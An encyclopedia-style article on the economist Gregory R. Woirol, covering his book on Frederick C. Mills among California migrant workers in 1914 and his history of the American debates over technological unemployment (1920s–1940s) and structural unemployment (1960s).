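# Gregory R. Woirol and the history of American debates over machines and unemployment

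## Woirol's career and his book on migrant workers in 1914

Gregory R. Woirol (born 1948) is an American economist and historian of economic thought who taught at Whittier College, a small liberal arts college in southern California, from 1976. He studies how Americans have argued over whether machines put people out of work. His main book, *The Technological Unemployment and Structural Unemployment Debates* (1996), covers two such debates among economists, one that began in the late 1920s and one in the 1960s. An earlier book, *In the Floating Army* (1992), is about a young investigator who lived among California's migrant workers in 1914, and a 2018 article is about a Depression-era campaign to tax labor-saving machinery.

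Gregory R. Woirol's history of the American debates over machines and unemployment finds readers outside economics because the dispute keeps returning. The economic historian Ben Schneider points out in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that the fear of mass joblessness comes back with every wave of major innovation, most recently with AI. Many economists doubt that the fear has ever come true on a large scale. Schneider notes that one of their arguments is that similar predictions circulated in the 1960s, and unemployment in rich countries did not obviously rise. Many other people who write about automation also draw on history, as Schneider and Vipond (2023) observe in *The Past and Future of Work*. Such arguments need reliable histories, and there are few of the American debates. In *What is Technological Unemployment*, Küsters and Schneider (2025) single out two historians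 for the most detailed work on the subject, Woirol for the debate among economists and Amy Sue Bix for the debate among the public and policymakers.

### Three kinds of unemployment

Economists sort joblessness by its cause, and three causes come up again and again in the debates Woirol wrote about.

*Technological unemployment* is joblessness caused by changes in production methods that reduce the labor needed for a given output. Suppose a cannery needs twenty packers to fill a day's orders, then buys a machine and needs only ten. The other ten are technologically unemployed until they find other work.

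*Structural unemployment* is joblessness that persists because workers' skills or locations do not match the jobs on offer. For example, miners who lose their jobs when a mine closes cannot fill nursing vacancies at hospitals two hundred miles away.

*Deficient-demand unemployment* is joblessness that occurs because total spending in the economy, or aggregate demand, is too low to employ everyone. In a slump, families eat out less, and restaurants lay off cooks who have the right skills and live in the right town. Other restaurants aren't hiring, because their customers have cut back too.

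Cases can be harder to classify than the definitions suggest. Whether the cannery's ten packers lose their jobs depends on sales. If the cannery cuts its prices and sells twice as many cans, it needs all twenty packers again. If sales rise by only half, it needs fifteen, and five lose their jobs. The *Oxford Dictionary of Economics*, in the entry that Küsters and Schneider quote, likewise allows that employment in the industry may rise if buyers respond strongly enough to the lower price, and that the firms that build the machines may hire more workers. The entry adds that workers may still end up jobless if the new jobs require skills they lack. Technological unemployment has then become structural unemployment, and the 1987 *Palgrave* dictionary refers readers who look up "technological unemployment" to its entry on "structural unemployment".

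Küsters and Schneider find a deeper problem in how economists use the term "technological unemployment." Some apply it to individuals or occupations, others only to a rise in the economy's overall unemployment rate. Few say how long the unemployment must last. If all ten packers find work elsewhere within three months, one economist can count ten cases of technological unemployment and another none, both citing the same figures as proof.

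Telling structural unemployment from deficient-demand unemployment is a little easier, at least in principle, because the two should behave differently over time. If the cause is a poor match between workers and jobs, the mismatch should remain after business recovers. The Stanford business school's summary of *United States Labor Market* describes such a test on a recent American recession. Mismatch rose during the recession and then fell at the same rate, which is consistent with a cyclical cause, weak demand. The distinction matters because more spending would put the cooks back to work but do little for the miners, who need retraining or a way to move.

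The central disagreement about technological unemployment is over speed. One camp holds that labor-saving innovations raise productivity (output per worker or per hour worked) faster than demand for the product grows, so some workers stay displaced for five to ten years. The other camp replies that firms pass their savings on as lower prices and buyers respond quickly, so output rises and jobs survive. VoxEU's *The labour market consequences of technology adoption* cites Woirol's 1996 book in support of the second camp, alongside the nineteenth-century economists McCulloch and Say. This is an odd use of the book, because a reviewer for the library magazine *Choice*, in a notice that appears with the publisher's description, called it an evenhanded survey of the literature, and such a survey is weak evidence that either camp was right.

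### Training and posts at Whittier

Woirol earned a B.A. from the University of Washington and a Ph.D. from the University of California, Berkeley, according to the faculty list in Whittier College's 2011–13 catalog. Whittier hired him as an instructor in 1976. He became an assistant professor in 1980, an associate professor in 1983 and a full professor in 1986, according to Encyclopedia.com's entry *Woirol, Gregory R*. He headed his department from 1984 to 1987 and from 1990 to 1993, and was associate academic dean of liberal education from 1986 to 1990. Both of his books were published after his term as associate dean.

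Woirol held two endowed chairs. The publisher's description of the 1996 book lists him as holder of the Richard and Billie Deihl Distinguished Chair, which two alumni established in 1993 for a professor with a record of teaching, service and scholarship. The later catalog lists him as the Douglas W. Ferguson Professor of Economics and Business Administration, a chair that a local savings and loan company endowed in 1986 in honor of its retiring chairman. In June 2014 Whittier College (2014) announced that the Ferguson chair would go to Roger White, an economist who studies trade and immigration. The college makes these appointments for five-year terms, so the change does not establish when Woirol retired.

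Neither the college's pages nor the reference entries give a retirement date or the subject of his dissertation. The dissertation may be *Economics as an Empirical Science: A Case Study*, a 1980 work that the library catalog EconBiz lists under his name in its record for Woirol (1999), *The Contributions of Frederick C. Mills*. He moved up from instructor to assistant professor in 1980, a step that often follows the completion of a doctorate.

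### *In the Floating Army*

Woirol's first book is about people at the bottom of the labor market and contains little economic theory. It describes migrant workers in the American West on the eve of the First World War, men who followed seasonal jobs from camp to camp and often rode freight trains without paying. Contemporaries called them floaters. Many of them sympathized with the Industrial Workers of the World (I.W.W.), a radical union that organized the unskilled. *The Floater*, an essay by the I.W.W. organizer Charles Ashleigh (1914) in the July issue of the *International Socialist Review*, portrayed these workers and helped create the popular image of the I.W.W. man as a hobo with a blanket roll.

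California's government saw the same men as a source of trouble. Unrest among migrant laborers was growing, and the state's Commission of Immigration and Housing sent Frederick C. Mills, a twenty-two-year-old Berkeley graduate on its staff of investigators, to spend two months finding out why. Carleton Parker, then the commission's executive secretary, also had a scholarly interest in the question. He held the post from November 1913 to November 1914, and a year after leaving it he published a paper on the same workers, "The California Casual and His Revolt," in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. A "casual" was a laborer employers hired for a short job and then let go.

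Mills traveled as "Fred Carr," walking the roads and riding the rails, and kept a journal. He worked in the orange trade and in a lumber camp in the Sierra Nevada. The historian William Earl Weeks (1993) describes the journal in a review of *In the Floating Army*. In the orange work, Mills lifted between 500 and 700 fifty-pound crates a day, or roughly twelve to eighteen tons of fruit. "I no longer wonder why there are so many I.W.W.s," he wrote. Elsewhere he wished that the "complacent philosophers" who defended the existing order could feel for a few days what these workers suffered. Toward the end of the book he describes a social unrest "boiling and seething on the underside of the thin crust" on which society rests.

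The journal also records divisions among the migrants. Mills found that even in the hobos' makeshift camps, which they called jungles, a color line separated white and non-white laborers who might otherwise have united. Weeks takes Mills's observations as confirmation that the I.W.W. was widely popular among California's unskilled workers, and attributes this to the lack of any alternative, since the craft unions wanted nothing to do with such men and employers wanted them only to harvest crops or cut timber.

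Mills's journal is strong evidence of what the work was like and how it changed him, but weaker evidence of how many migrants shared the I.W.W.'s aims. He did the work himself under a false name, so he presumably heard things that no one would have told a state official, and he wrote down what he felt while his back still hurt. But he was one observer for two months in a handful of places, and he was a middle-class graduate who could leave whenever he liked. His employer had also sent him specifically to look into unrest.

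Mills recommended reforms, but nothing came of them. Weeks blames war fever, which turned the commission's attention from working conditions to investigating anti-war sentiment. That is probably part of the reason, but it explains 1917 better than 1915, since the United States did not enter the war until April 1917, nearly three years after the trip. The commission had also lost Parker within months of Mills's journey.

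Woirol turned this material into a 168-page illustrated book with a bibliography and an index, and quoted passages from the journal throughout. Weeks credits him with preserving Mills's experience.

### Mills as an economist

Mills (1892–1964), who had hauled oranges as a young man, became one of the leading American economists of his generation. He earned his doctorate at Columbia University under Wesley Clair Mitchell, the country's foremost student of business cycles. According to the encyclopedia article *Frederick C. Mills*, he taught at Columbia from 1919 to 1959 and did research at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private institute known for its economic statistics, from 1925 to 1953. He was president of the American Economic Association in 1940.

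Mills's first book, *Contemporary Theories of Unemployment and of Unemployment Relief*, appeared in 1917, three years after he came off the road. The Online Books Page's *More about Frederick Cecil Mills* lists it alongside a manual of statistical problems and tables and *The Behavior of Prices*, a statistical work that the National Bureau published in 1927. His later studies for the Bureau also covered productivity.

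Mills therefore connects the two halves of Woirol's work. Any economist who wants to know whether machines are displacing labor has to measure output, hours and employment, and Mills belonged to the institute and the school of thought that did much of this measuring in the 1920s and 1930s. His 1917 book is a stronger connection than the research on productivity, because it shows that he took up unemployment as a theoretical problem almost as soon as he had finished meeting the unemployed. The dates suggest that his two months in the orange groves may have led him to the subject, though Weeks reports only that he never forgot them.

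### The articles

Woirol returned to Mills in *The Contributions of Frederick C. Mills*, a 23-page article published in the *Journal of the History of Economic Thought* in 1999. The opening, reproduced on Cambridge University Press's page for the article, describes a profession that could not agree on what kind of knowledge to seek. The 1920s and 1930s were the high point of American institutionalism, a school that preferred studying actual institutions and statistics to deducing conclusions from general principles. Woirol places a long argument over method between two public quarrels. The first was a smaller one in the 1920s. The second, in the late 1940s, was over "measurement without theory," the charge that economists of the National Bureau's type collected numbers without a theory to interpret them.

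Woirol quotes the economist Paul Homan, who in 1928 found his colleagues further apart in their thinking than ever before. Homan would not predict whether economics would end up as a body of doctrines, a body of scientifically established facts, or a technique. Woirol comments that the winners are easy to pick out only in retrospect. Participants in the unemployment debates of those years who now seem to have missed the correct theory were often working before the profession had settled on a theory, or even on whether it needed one.

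In 2006 Woirol published "New Data, New Issues: The Origins of the Technological Unemployment Debates," which returns to the beginnings of the first of the two disputes covered in his 1996 book.

"Plans to end the Great Depression from the American public," a short study that had appeared in *Labor History* by January 2013, surveys the thousands of letters that workers and other members of the public sent to the Roosevelt administration with proposals for economic recovery. According to the abstract posted by Information for Practice (2013), almost all of the plans made economic sense, and a large proportion included suggestions that could have helped. A proposal can be coherent, and even point in the right direction, without being workable. The posted abstract doesn't name an author, so the attribution to Woirol is less secure than for his other articles.

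Woirol published "The Machine Taxers" in *History of Political Economy* in 2018. The paper is about one proposal that had a popular following in the 1930s, a tax on labor-saving machines.

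## The debate over technological unemployment, 1927 to the 1940s

In his 1996 book, Woirol traces two debates, each from its origins, through the theories and evidence, to the point where it died down. Five chapters cover technological unemployment, and four cover the structural unemployment dispute of the 1960s. A review on the bookseller Powell's website says both periods challenged economists' general optimism about technology.

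A short opening chapter covers the nineteenth-century "machinery question." In 1821 David Ricardo, the most influential English economist of his day, withdrew his earlier view that machinery benefited everyone and conceded that it could leave some laborers without work. His contemporary J. R. McCulloch held that such unemployment could not last, because an economy that can sell everything it produces can also employ everyone who wants a job.

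### Fewer workers, more goods

In the early 1920s Americans worried about having too few workers. Congress restricted immigration in 1921 and 1924, and the National Bureau of Economic Research set out to learn whether machines could do the rough work that immigrants had done. By the time the economist Harry Jerome published the results in *Mechanization in Industry* (1934), Americans worried instead about having too few jobs. Jerome recalls that people had begun to ask whether the machine was "doing its work too well," since there seemed to be a good deal of unemployment even when business was active.

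New statistics did much to change the question. The census of manufactures for 1923 showed fewer factory wage earners than in 1919, and the 1925 census showed another decline. The economist W. I. King said in 1930 that these figures had "conjured up a new spectre, technological unemployment," and a speaker repeated his remark to Congress in the hearings published as *Unemployment in the United States*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published productivity indexes for eleven industries in 1926 and early 1927, and in March 1928 Woodlief Thomas published indexes for industry as a whole going back to 1899. Ewan Clague, who had constructed the Bureau's indexes, lists both sets in his memorandum for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Report of the Advisory Committee on Employment Statistics* (1931). Anyone could now see that output was rising while factory employment fell. Woirol called his 2006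 article on the origins of the debate "New Data, New Issues," which suggests that he thinks these figures did much to start it.

Productivity rose unusually fast in the 1920s. F. C. Mills, by then at the National Bureau, estimated that output per factory wage earner grew 3.8 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, compared with 1.7 percent from 1899 to 1914. Organized labor reported in a statement to Congress, which also appears in *Unemployment in the United States*, that factories made 42 percent more goods in 1929 than in 1919 with 585,000 fewer workers.

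Manufacturing then slowed in the second half of 1927 and early 1928, as *The new industrial revolution and wages* recounts, and the statistics became a public issue. In February 1928 the *New Republic* endorsed the economist Sumner Slichter's view that much of the current unemployment came from rising productivity rather than the business cycle. The same month, the *New York Times* ran the headline "March of the Machine Makes Idle Hands." History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History* judges that article overstated because unemployment was only 4.2 percent, but nobody could have checked the rate in 1928. President Hoover said in 1930 that the April 1930 census had given the country its first accurate base for measuring unemployment.

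The Senate ordered an investigation in March 1928. A year later the National Bureau published *Recent Economic Changes in the United States*, a survey for a committee that Hoover had chaired. According to the book chapter *Technological unemployment* (2019), the survey was one of the first documents to use that term, and it called for "continuing attention" to "this newer problem."

### What the early studies measured

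Isador Lubin (1929) studied what happens to workers who lose their jobs to machines, which productivity figures cannot show. For *The absorption of the unemployed by American industry*, a 42-page Brookings Institution pamphlet, he surveyed 754 workers laid off by factories in Baltimore, Chicago and Worcester, Massachusetts, because of technical improvements.

Labor's statement in *Unemployment in the United States* gives many of Lubin's results. Of those who found work, only 11.5 percent did so within a month. More than 60 percent had been out of work for over three months, and 32 percent for six months or longer. Of the workers with new jobs, 48 percent took lower pay and 54 percent had to change to a completely different kind of work. Experienced clothing cutters became gas station attendants, and a licensed engineer became a caretaker in a public park. Only 15 percent of the 754 found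 jobs in the "newer" industries, such as garages, hotels and beauty parlors, which optimists expected to take in displaced factory workers.

Labor chose these figures to support a program of shorter hours and higher wages, but other surveys found similar hardship. Robert Myers studied more than 500 skilled cutters who had lost jobs in Chicago's clothing industry between 1922 and 1926. About 54 percent earned at least as much in their new jobs as before, compared with 46 percent in Lubin's survey, according to "The Effects of Mechanization," a chapter in Jerome (1934). Clague and R. J. Couper followed some 1,200 rubber workers after two Connecticut factories shut down in 1929, and found that an even smaller share matched their old earnings, especially among women. Those workers were probably looking for jobs as the Depression began, so weak demand may explain part of their trouble.

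None of these surveys could show whether machines had reduced the total number of jobs. A cutter who found work pumping gas may have taken a job that someone else would have had, and a cutter who found nothing may have lived in a city where thousands of other people were being hired. In 1932, David Weintraub instead used figures for whole industries. For each year from 1920 to 1929, he split the change in employment into a part due to changes in output per worker and a part due to changes in total output.

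Weintraub estimated that greater efficiency in manufacturing made 32 of every 100 workers employed in 1920 unnecessary, while growth in output made room for 27 of them. Manufacturing thus lost 2,832,000 jobs and regained 2,416,000, a net loss of 416,000. Adding railroads and coal mines raised the net loss to 1,003,000. The Marxist writer Lewis Corey, in *The Decline of American Capitalism*, took this as proof that American industry had begun to displace labor absolutely for the first time. Yet the yearly figures Corey prints show how much demand mattered. In the slump of 1921, manufacturing lost 2,045,000 jobs to falling output and 163,000 to greater efficiency.

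Jerome had several reservations about such estimates. Weintraub's "efficiency" includes better management, mergers and the closing of bad plants as well as new machines. His totals also count jobs that an industry would have needed at the old level of productivity, whether or not anyone ever held them. Jerome also shows that the results depend on the method used. For six tire plants between 1922 and 1929, four reasonable methods give displacements from 13,215 to 35,888 workers. Finally, Weintraub covered only industries where employment was shrinking, while trade and services were growing. It is harder to say whether they grew enough to make up for the losses. Wesley Clair Mitchell, Mills's old teacher, thought they had not, and estimated in 1929 that unemployment had risen by at least 650,000 between 1920 and 1927.

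Weintraub's most useful finding may be that absorption took about a year and a half in manufacturing when no recession interfered. Clague had asked in his memorandum, "How long is the 'long run'?" If machines keep displacing people and each person spends months looking for work, some people are always technologically unemployed, even if they all eventually find jobs. Weintraub's 2,832,000 jobs over nine years come to about 315,000 a year. With a lag of a year and a half, roughly 470,000 would be awaiting replacement at any time. Because Weintraub counted jobs and not people, this figure is closer to a ceiling than an estimate. Jerome doubted that machines created an ever larger body of permanently unemployed people, but he accepted that a pool of changing individuals could be a more or less permanent addition to unemployment.

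### The purchasing-power argument, 1927–29

Woirol identifies three periods in which economists largely agreed on the theory of technological unemployment: 1927–29, 1933–40 and the mid to late 1940s. The EconoSpeak blog post *The 'Technology' Trap* (2014) reprints the passage in which he dates them, along with much of a 1942 *American Economic Review* article by Hans Neisser, a German-speaking émigré. Neisser called the theory "a stepchild of economic science," and his article is the main reply to the positions of the first two periods.

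The first position rests on Say's law, the doctrine that producing goods generates enough income to buy them, so general overproduction cannot last. Its leading American advocate was Paul Douglas of the University of Chicago, who restated it in a 1930 article and in *The Problem of Unemployment* (1931), written with Aaron Director. Douglas accepted that machines put people out of work, but he argued that a cheaper product leaves buyers with money to spend on something else. This spending, he held, creates as many jobs as the machine destroyed, a process economists call compensation.

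Suppose an industry employs 100 workers who make 1,000 units and sell them at $1 each. A new machine doubles productivity, and competition halves the price. The increase in sales depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. With a constant elasticity of 0.5, halving the price multiplies sales by the square root of two, to about 1,414 units. Each worker now makes 20 units instead of 10, so the industry needs about 71 workers.

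Twenty-nine people have lost their jobs, but buyers now spend only $707 on the product and have $293 left to spend elsewhere. If other industries employ one worker for every $10 of sales, that money supports about 29 new jobs, and total employment returns to 100.

The numbers match because the example assumes that they will. Neisser pointed out that other industries must be able to produce more without raising their prices, or part of the $293 will go into higher prices and create no jobs. In *"Permanent" Technological Unemployment Reconsidered*, a McGill University master's thesis that tests later writing against Neisser's criticisms, Bakvis (1973) stresses Neisser's other main objection, that the example works only if a dollar of sales supports the same amount of employment in every industry. If the industries where people spend their savings need $20 of sales per worker, the $293 creates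 only about 15 jobs, and about half of the displaced workers remain unemployed. If people instead spend the money on haircuts, at $5 of sales per barber, it creates more jobs than the machine destroyed.

Douglas also recognized that displaced workers have no wages to spend while they look for work, so other businesses lose customers and may lay people off too. He wrote that permanent technological unemployment was impossible, and then that this temporary loss of spending kept the process from working with full precision. Corey quotes both passages and reasonably asks why Douglas was so sure of the first claim.

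The argument is weakest when the price does not fall. Suppose the owners keep charging $1 and still sell 1,000 units. They now need only 50 workers, and the wages they no longer pay become profit. If they spend or invest that profit, it can still create jobs elsewhere, but if they leave it unspent, the 50 lost jobs are not replaced. According to Corey, prices did not in fact fall as productivity rose between 1923 and 1929.

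Neisser also discussed an older argument, from Ricardo and John Stuart Mill, that does not rely on Say's law. Mill wrote that "demand for commodities is not demand for labor." On this view, employment depends on the capital that employers set aside to pay wages, and spending more on goods does not by itself enlarge that fund. Economists who held this view expected compensation as a general rule but allowed for exceptions. Neisser saw little merit in either approach.

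### The flexible-price argument, 1933–40

By 1933 mass unemployment had made it hard to maintain that displaced workers would soon find new jobs. A more modest argument prevailed for the rest of the decade. According to this argument, when machines displace workers, the unemployed compete for jobs and wages fall. Because labor is cheaper, firms hire more people and choose equipment that uses more labor. Once wages, prices, interest rates and the stock of equipment have adjusted, everyone who wants to work at the going wage has a job. If unemployment persists, something must be preventing the adjustment. Alvin Hansen, for example, had argued against Douglas that rigid wages could delay displaced workers' return to work and, under certain conditions, prevent it.

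Unlike Douglas's argument, this one could be reconciled with the Depression. An economist could attribute the unemployment of millions to wages and prices that had not fallen far enough. The theory is also hard to test, because any amount of unemployment is consistent with it as long as some price is rigid.

Neisser thought that the flexible-price argument stood on "much firmer ground" than its predecessors because it claimed less, but he denied that it gave the clear answer its supporters wanted. Part of the difficulty is that firms cannot hire displaced workers until the buildings and equipment they need have been financed and built, which takes time. Bakvis illustrates the problem with a later example by the economist Herbert Simon, in which an invention eventually raises real wages 7.2 times but requires twelve times as much capital. Simon expected this capital to come from a modest increase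 in the share of output that people invest. Bakvis objects that the larger output does not exist until the capital is in place, so a long period of low wages or unemployment could come first. Because new inventions keep arriving, much of the economy may also never reach the final state that the theory describes.

Neisser thought that popular opinion "vastly exaggerates" technological unemployment, and he did not conclude that machines had caused the Depression. He considered the unemployment statistics useless for either confirming or refuting the theory. Few people fall toward the center of the earth at 33 feet per second, he remarked, but nobody takes this as evidence against gravity. Other forces hold them up, just as other forces had kept employment growing despite the machines. To isolate the effect of machines, economists would have to hold those other forces constant, which they had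 not done in their studies of the 1920s and 1930s.

### The Keynesian view and the return of confidence

John Maynard Keynes gave a general reason to doubt that the economy would correct itself. In *The General Theory* (1936), he argued that people may save more than businesses want to invest. The unspent profit in the example is saving of this kind. Firms then cannot sell all they produce, so they cut output and lay off workers, and the economy can settle well short of full employment. Cutting wages may not restore employment, because it also reduces what workers can spend. Woirol finds that by the mid to late 1940s economists had used these ideas to reach a third consensus, that no mechanism guarantees work for people displaced by machines.

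Woirol names Neisser among the economists whose work illustrates this consensus. Bakvis reads him differently, noting that Neisser referred to Keynes only a few times and took his alternative from Marx, for whom employment depends on how fast businesses accumulate equipment that needs workers. The difference matters for policy. More government spending can help if displaced workers lack jobs because people spend too little, but Bakvis argues that it can help only for a while if the cause is too little equipment for them to work with. The two readings are partly compatible, since Neisser shared the Keynesian conclusion that nothing guarantees reabsorption, whatever his reasons for it.

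Woirol writes that by the early 1950s professional opinion "had returned to the confident views of the late 1920s," even though the Keynesian conclusion sounds more pessimistic than Douglas's. He attributes this to full employment during the Second World War and the spread of Keynesian ideas about how to maintain it. Economists now believed that governments could find work for displaced workers, though they no longer believed that markets would do so automatically.

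The war was good evidence for part of this belief, that enough demand could overcome displacement. If the machines of the 1920s and 1930s had made millions of people unemployable, no amount of spending could have put them back to work so quickly. But the war also took millions of men out of the civilian labor force, and governments do not spend on that scale in peacetime.

Economists may also have lost interest. An Econlib post about a history of the public debate says that Keynesian theory "crowded out" the subject after 1940. That would explain why the confidence returned even though no one had settled the old questions about how long displaced workers stay unemployed. Küsters and Schneider examined all 153 articles that use the term "technological unemployment" in twelve leading economics journals and found a surprising degree of agreement that technological change may cause unemployment,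 so the renewed confidence does not mean that economists again thought this impossible.

### Electricity and concrete in the Depression

Decades later, the economist Miguel Morin did some of what Neisser had asked for. His study, which he summarizes for VoxEU, examines how cheaper electricity affected concrete plants during the Depression. Morin needed differences in the price of electricity that were unrelated to how well each plant was doing. Comparing plants by how much electricity they used would prove little, because a growing firm might buy more electric machinery and also hire more people.

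He found them in how states generated their power. Hydroelectric power was cheap at first, and its price fell slowly because the technology left little room for improvement. Coal power started out more expensive, but its price fell much faster as the technology improved. Morin used coal's share of each state's power to predict how far the price of electricity fell, and compared concrete plants across 42 states. Concrete suited this comparison because it is heavy and hardens quickly, so plants must be near their customers and cannot move to wherever power is cheap. He collected the figures for individual plants from thousands of handwritten records.

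Where electricity became cheaper, plants used more electric machinery per worker and productivity rose. Cheaper electricity explains 15 to 25 percent of the change in machinery per worker, productivity, and labor's share of income. It had no statistically significant effect on output but explains 15 percent of the fall in employment. Firms lowered their prices, as Douglas would have expected, but customers did not buy enough additional concrete to save the jobs.

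The study is better evidence than Lubin or Weintraub could produce, provided that coal states did not differ from hydroelectric states in other ways that affected concrete plants. Morin checked several possible differences, including the importance of agriculture, the housing boom of the 1920s and nearby dam construction, and the results held. But they cover only the first half of the worked example, in which the industry cuts jobs, and 85 percent of the fall in employment at the plants had other causes. Morin acknowledges that people who saved money on concrete may have spent it elsewhere and created jobs there, which his data cannot show.

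The effect on employment was also larger in counties where the Depression was more severe, as measured by the fall in farm output. Morin argues that this is because a slump pushes firms to adopt labor-saving methods they might otherwise have put off. If so, workers lost their jobs to machines where they had the least chance of finding other work.

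## The debate over structural unemployment in the 1960s

By the early 1950s economists were again confident that people who lost their jobs to machines would find work, provided the government kept total spending high enough. Over the next decade unemployment fell after each recession, but not to its old level. The MIT economist Robert Solow gave the figures in a 1964 lecture, which appears in the U.S. Congress' *1965 Manpower Report of the President* (1965). Unemployment averaged 4 percent from 1947 to 1953 and 5.5 percent from 1954 to 1963. Recessions alone could not explain the increase, because unemployment was also higher at the peaks of booms. In March 1964, after three years of expansion, it was still 5.4 percent.

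Automation was in the news during the same years. Time's *The Automation Jobless* reported that 50 people at the Census Bureau now did tabulations that had required 4,100 statisticians in 1950, and that auto industry employment had fallen from 746,000 in 1955 to 614,000. Commentary's *Automation and the State* reported that the country had 20,000 computers by 1963 and cited a disputed government estimate that new technology had eliminated more than a million factory jobs between 1953 and 1959. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) wrote to President Johnson of its "feeling of foreboding about the nation's future." Some of the numbers exaggerated the problem. The auto figures, for example, started from 1955, a boom year for cars, so employment in almost any later year would look low by comparison.

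### Killingsworth against the Council

Charles Killingsworth, a labor economist at Michigan State University, was a leading advocate of the structural explanation. He argued that technology and other changes had "twisted" the demand for labor away from people with little schooling and toward the well educated. *Negro Unemployment* (Killingsworth, 1966) gives the example of manufacturing, which employed about as many people in early 1965 as in 1953, but with a million fewer blue-collar workers and a million more white-collar workers. Meanwhile, rising farm productivity had pushed millions of people into the cities, where they competed for the least skilled jobs. Killingsworth granted that most displaced workers found new jobs and that the labor force was becoming better educated, but he thought it was not changing fast enough.

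Walter Heller, who chaired President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, blamed unemployment on deficient demand. According to Killingsworth's *Structural unemployment without quotation marks* (1979), the Council reasoned that when the economy recovers and incomes rise, a progressive tax system collects revenue faster than the government increases its spending. The Council argued that this "fiscal drag" takes money out of the economy and stops the recovery before full employment. Heller told a Senate committee in October 1963 that a large tax cut would by itself reduce unemployment to 4 percent. The Council also expected the groups and places with the most unemployment to benefit most.

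The Council relied on the labor market to deal with any mismatch. In Solow's account, a shortage of skilled workers raises their wages relative to those of unskilled workers, so employers find ways to use less skilled people. Goods that need a lot of skilled labor also become more expensive, so customers buy other things. Killingsworth replied that researchers had found actual labor markets to be much less flexible. Workers knew little about jobs elsewhere and often could not move to them, and employers almost never redesigned jobs in peacetime to suit the people available.

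The two sides were closer on policy than their quarrel suggests. Killingsworth supported the tax cut and the Council did not oppose retraining, but they disagreed about how far an increase in spending could reduce unemployment. In *Comments on "The Concept of Job Vacancies in a Dynamic Theory"* (1966), by Killingsworth, Lester and colleagues, Killingsworth recalls predicting in September 1963 that the tax cut would not bring unemployment much below 5 percent before employers ran short of the workers they needed. The difference between 5 and 4 percent unemployment was about 750,000 people.

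The government committed most of its money to the Council's approach. The tax cut was worth about $13 billion, a hundred times the budget of the main federal training program. That program trained 58,000 people in 1964. Killingsworth told the U.S. Congress that this was 1.5 percent of the average number of unemployed.

### Had the mix of the unemployed changed?

Solow accepted that some American unemployment was structural but denied that the amount had grown substantially. To test this, he proposed comparing two dates when overall demand was equally strong. If unemployment was higher at the later date, or more concentrated in certain groups, structural unemployment had increased. A high rate among unskilled workers at a single date would not show an increase, because they always suffer more in a slump. When the overall rate rose by one percentage point, the rate for unskilled laborers typically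 rose by 2.56 points and the rate for professional and technical workers by only 0.25.

Edward Denison compared unemployment by region in the censuses of April 1950 and April 1960. The overall rate was 5.1 percent in both, after an adjustment for a change in definition. In 1950 the states ranged from 2.1 percent in Iowa to 9.1 percent in Maine. By 1960 the range was narrower, with Nebraska lowest at 3.1 percent and West Virginia highest at 8.3 percent. Denison found the same narrowing among 149 metropolitan areas. This is good evidence that workers stranded in declining regions did not cause the rise in unemployment.

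Overall unemployment was nearly the same in 1954, 1959 and 1963, but the rate for teenage boys rose from 11.4 to 13.8 to 15.5 percent. By Solow's own rule, unemployment among this group had become more structural. Solow thought weak demand might still have caused the rise, since employers with many applicants can gradually replace inexperienced workers with experienced ones. He also estimated the excess unemployment at about 200,000 teenagers, less than a third of 1 percent of the labor force.

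Edward Kalachek's test by occupation and industry influenced other economists the most. He used data from 1948 to 1957 to estimate how unemployment in each group moved with the overall rate. He and the Council then used these relationships to predict each group's unemployment in 1962. If machines were making blue-collar workers unemployable, their actual unemployment rates should have been well above the predictions. The rate had risen 0.4 points more than predicted for unskilled laborers but 0.4 points less for semiskilled workers, and it was exactly as predicted for skilled craftsmen. In factories, unemployment had risen half a point less than predicted.

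Killingsworth objected that the occupational categories were too crude for this purpose. The "professional, technical and kindred" group included nuclear physicists and lion tamers, and about 40 percent of its members had no college degree. Nearly half of the "operatives," whom many analysts took to be factory workers threatened by machines, worked outside manufacturing.

Solow raised a related difficulty himself. Suppose a machine displaces a factory worker, who takes a temporary job in a store and then loses it. The government counts this person as an unemployed retail worker, so the figures understate unemployment among factory workers. Unemployment in wholesale and retail trade had risen a full point more than predicted. Solow reasoned that if displaced factory workers were being counted there, unemployment in trade would fall unusually slowly in a recovery. Between 1961 and 1962 it fell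 by 0.9 points, when past experience implied almost 1.1. The shortfall is small, and one year of recovery is a weak test.

### The test by education

Killingsworth preferred to sort workers by schooling, which is closer to what the twist is about. He compared April 1950 with March 1962. Unemployment had risen among men with twelve years of schooling or less, stayed about the same among men with some college, and fallen among college graduates. Solow answered by adding March 1957 to the comparison. The last row of the table shows the graduates' unemployment rate divided by the overall rate.

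| | April 1950 | March 1957 | March 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall unemployment | 6.2% | 4.1% | 6.0% |
| College graduates | 2.2% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Graduates' rate as a share of the overall rate | 35% | 15% | 23% |

The overall rate for 1950 differs from Denison's, and Solow warned that the 1950 figures might not be comparable with the later ones. Taken at face value, the first and last columns support Killingsworth, because overall unemployment was almost the same at both dates, as Solow's method requires, but the burden had shifted toward people with less education.

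The middle column is a problem for Killingsworth's argument. Graduates' advantage grew between 1950 and 1957, when overall unemployment was falling, and shrank between 1957 and 1962, when it was rising. If a growing mismatch had caused the rise after 1957, graduates' advantage should have grown. Killingsworth later protested that he had never claimed that structural unemployment suddenly increased in 1957. This fairly answers the charge that he got the timing wrong, but it doesn't provide a structural explanation for the rise in unemployment after 1957.

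Killingsworth also predicted from these figures that employers would run short of graduates well before overall unemployment fell to 4 percent, because so few graduates were out of work, and that other hiring would then stop too. Solow found this implausible because European countries had much lower unemployment with far fewer graduates. When jobs are scarce, employers can require a degree for work that does not need one, and these graduates can move to more demanding jobs when business improves. The 1957 figures also count against a bottleneck at 5 percent unemployment, since the overall rate was 4.1 percent that year and only 0.6 percent of graduates were unemployed.

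Unemployment among Black workers complicates both accounts. Their unemployment rate was about 60 percent above the white rate in 1948 and more than double it by 1954. Killingsworth found that the least-educated Black workers had less unemployment than Black high school graduates, so more schooling did not protect Black workers as it did white workers. He attributed much of Black workers' disadvantage to the loss of blue-collar jobs and to the movement of factories away from the northern cities where many Black families had settled. In his statement to the U.S. Congress, he doubted that weak demand, discrimination or lack of schooling could explain why the gap had grown.

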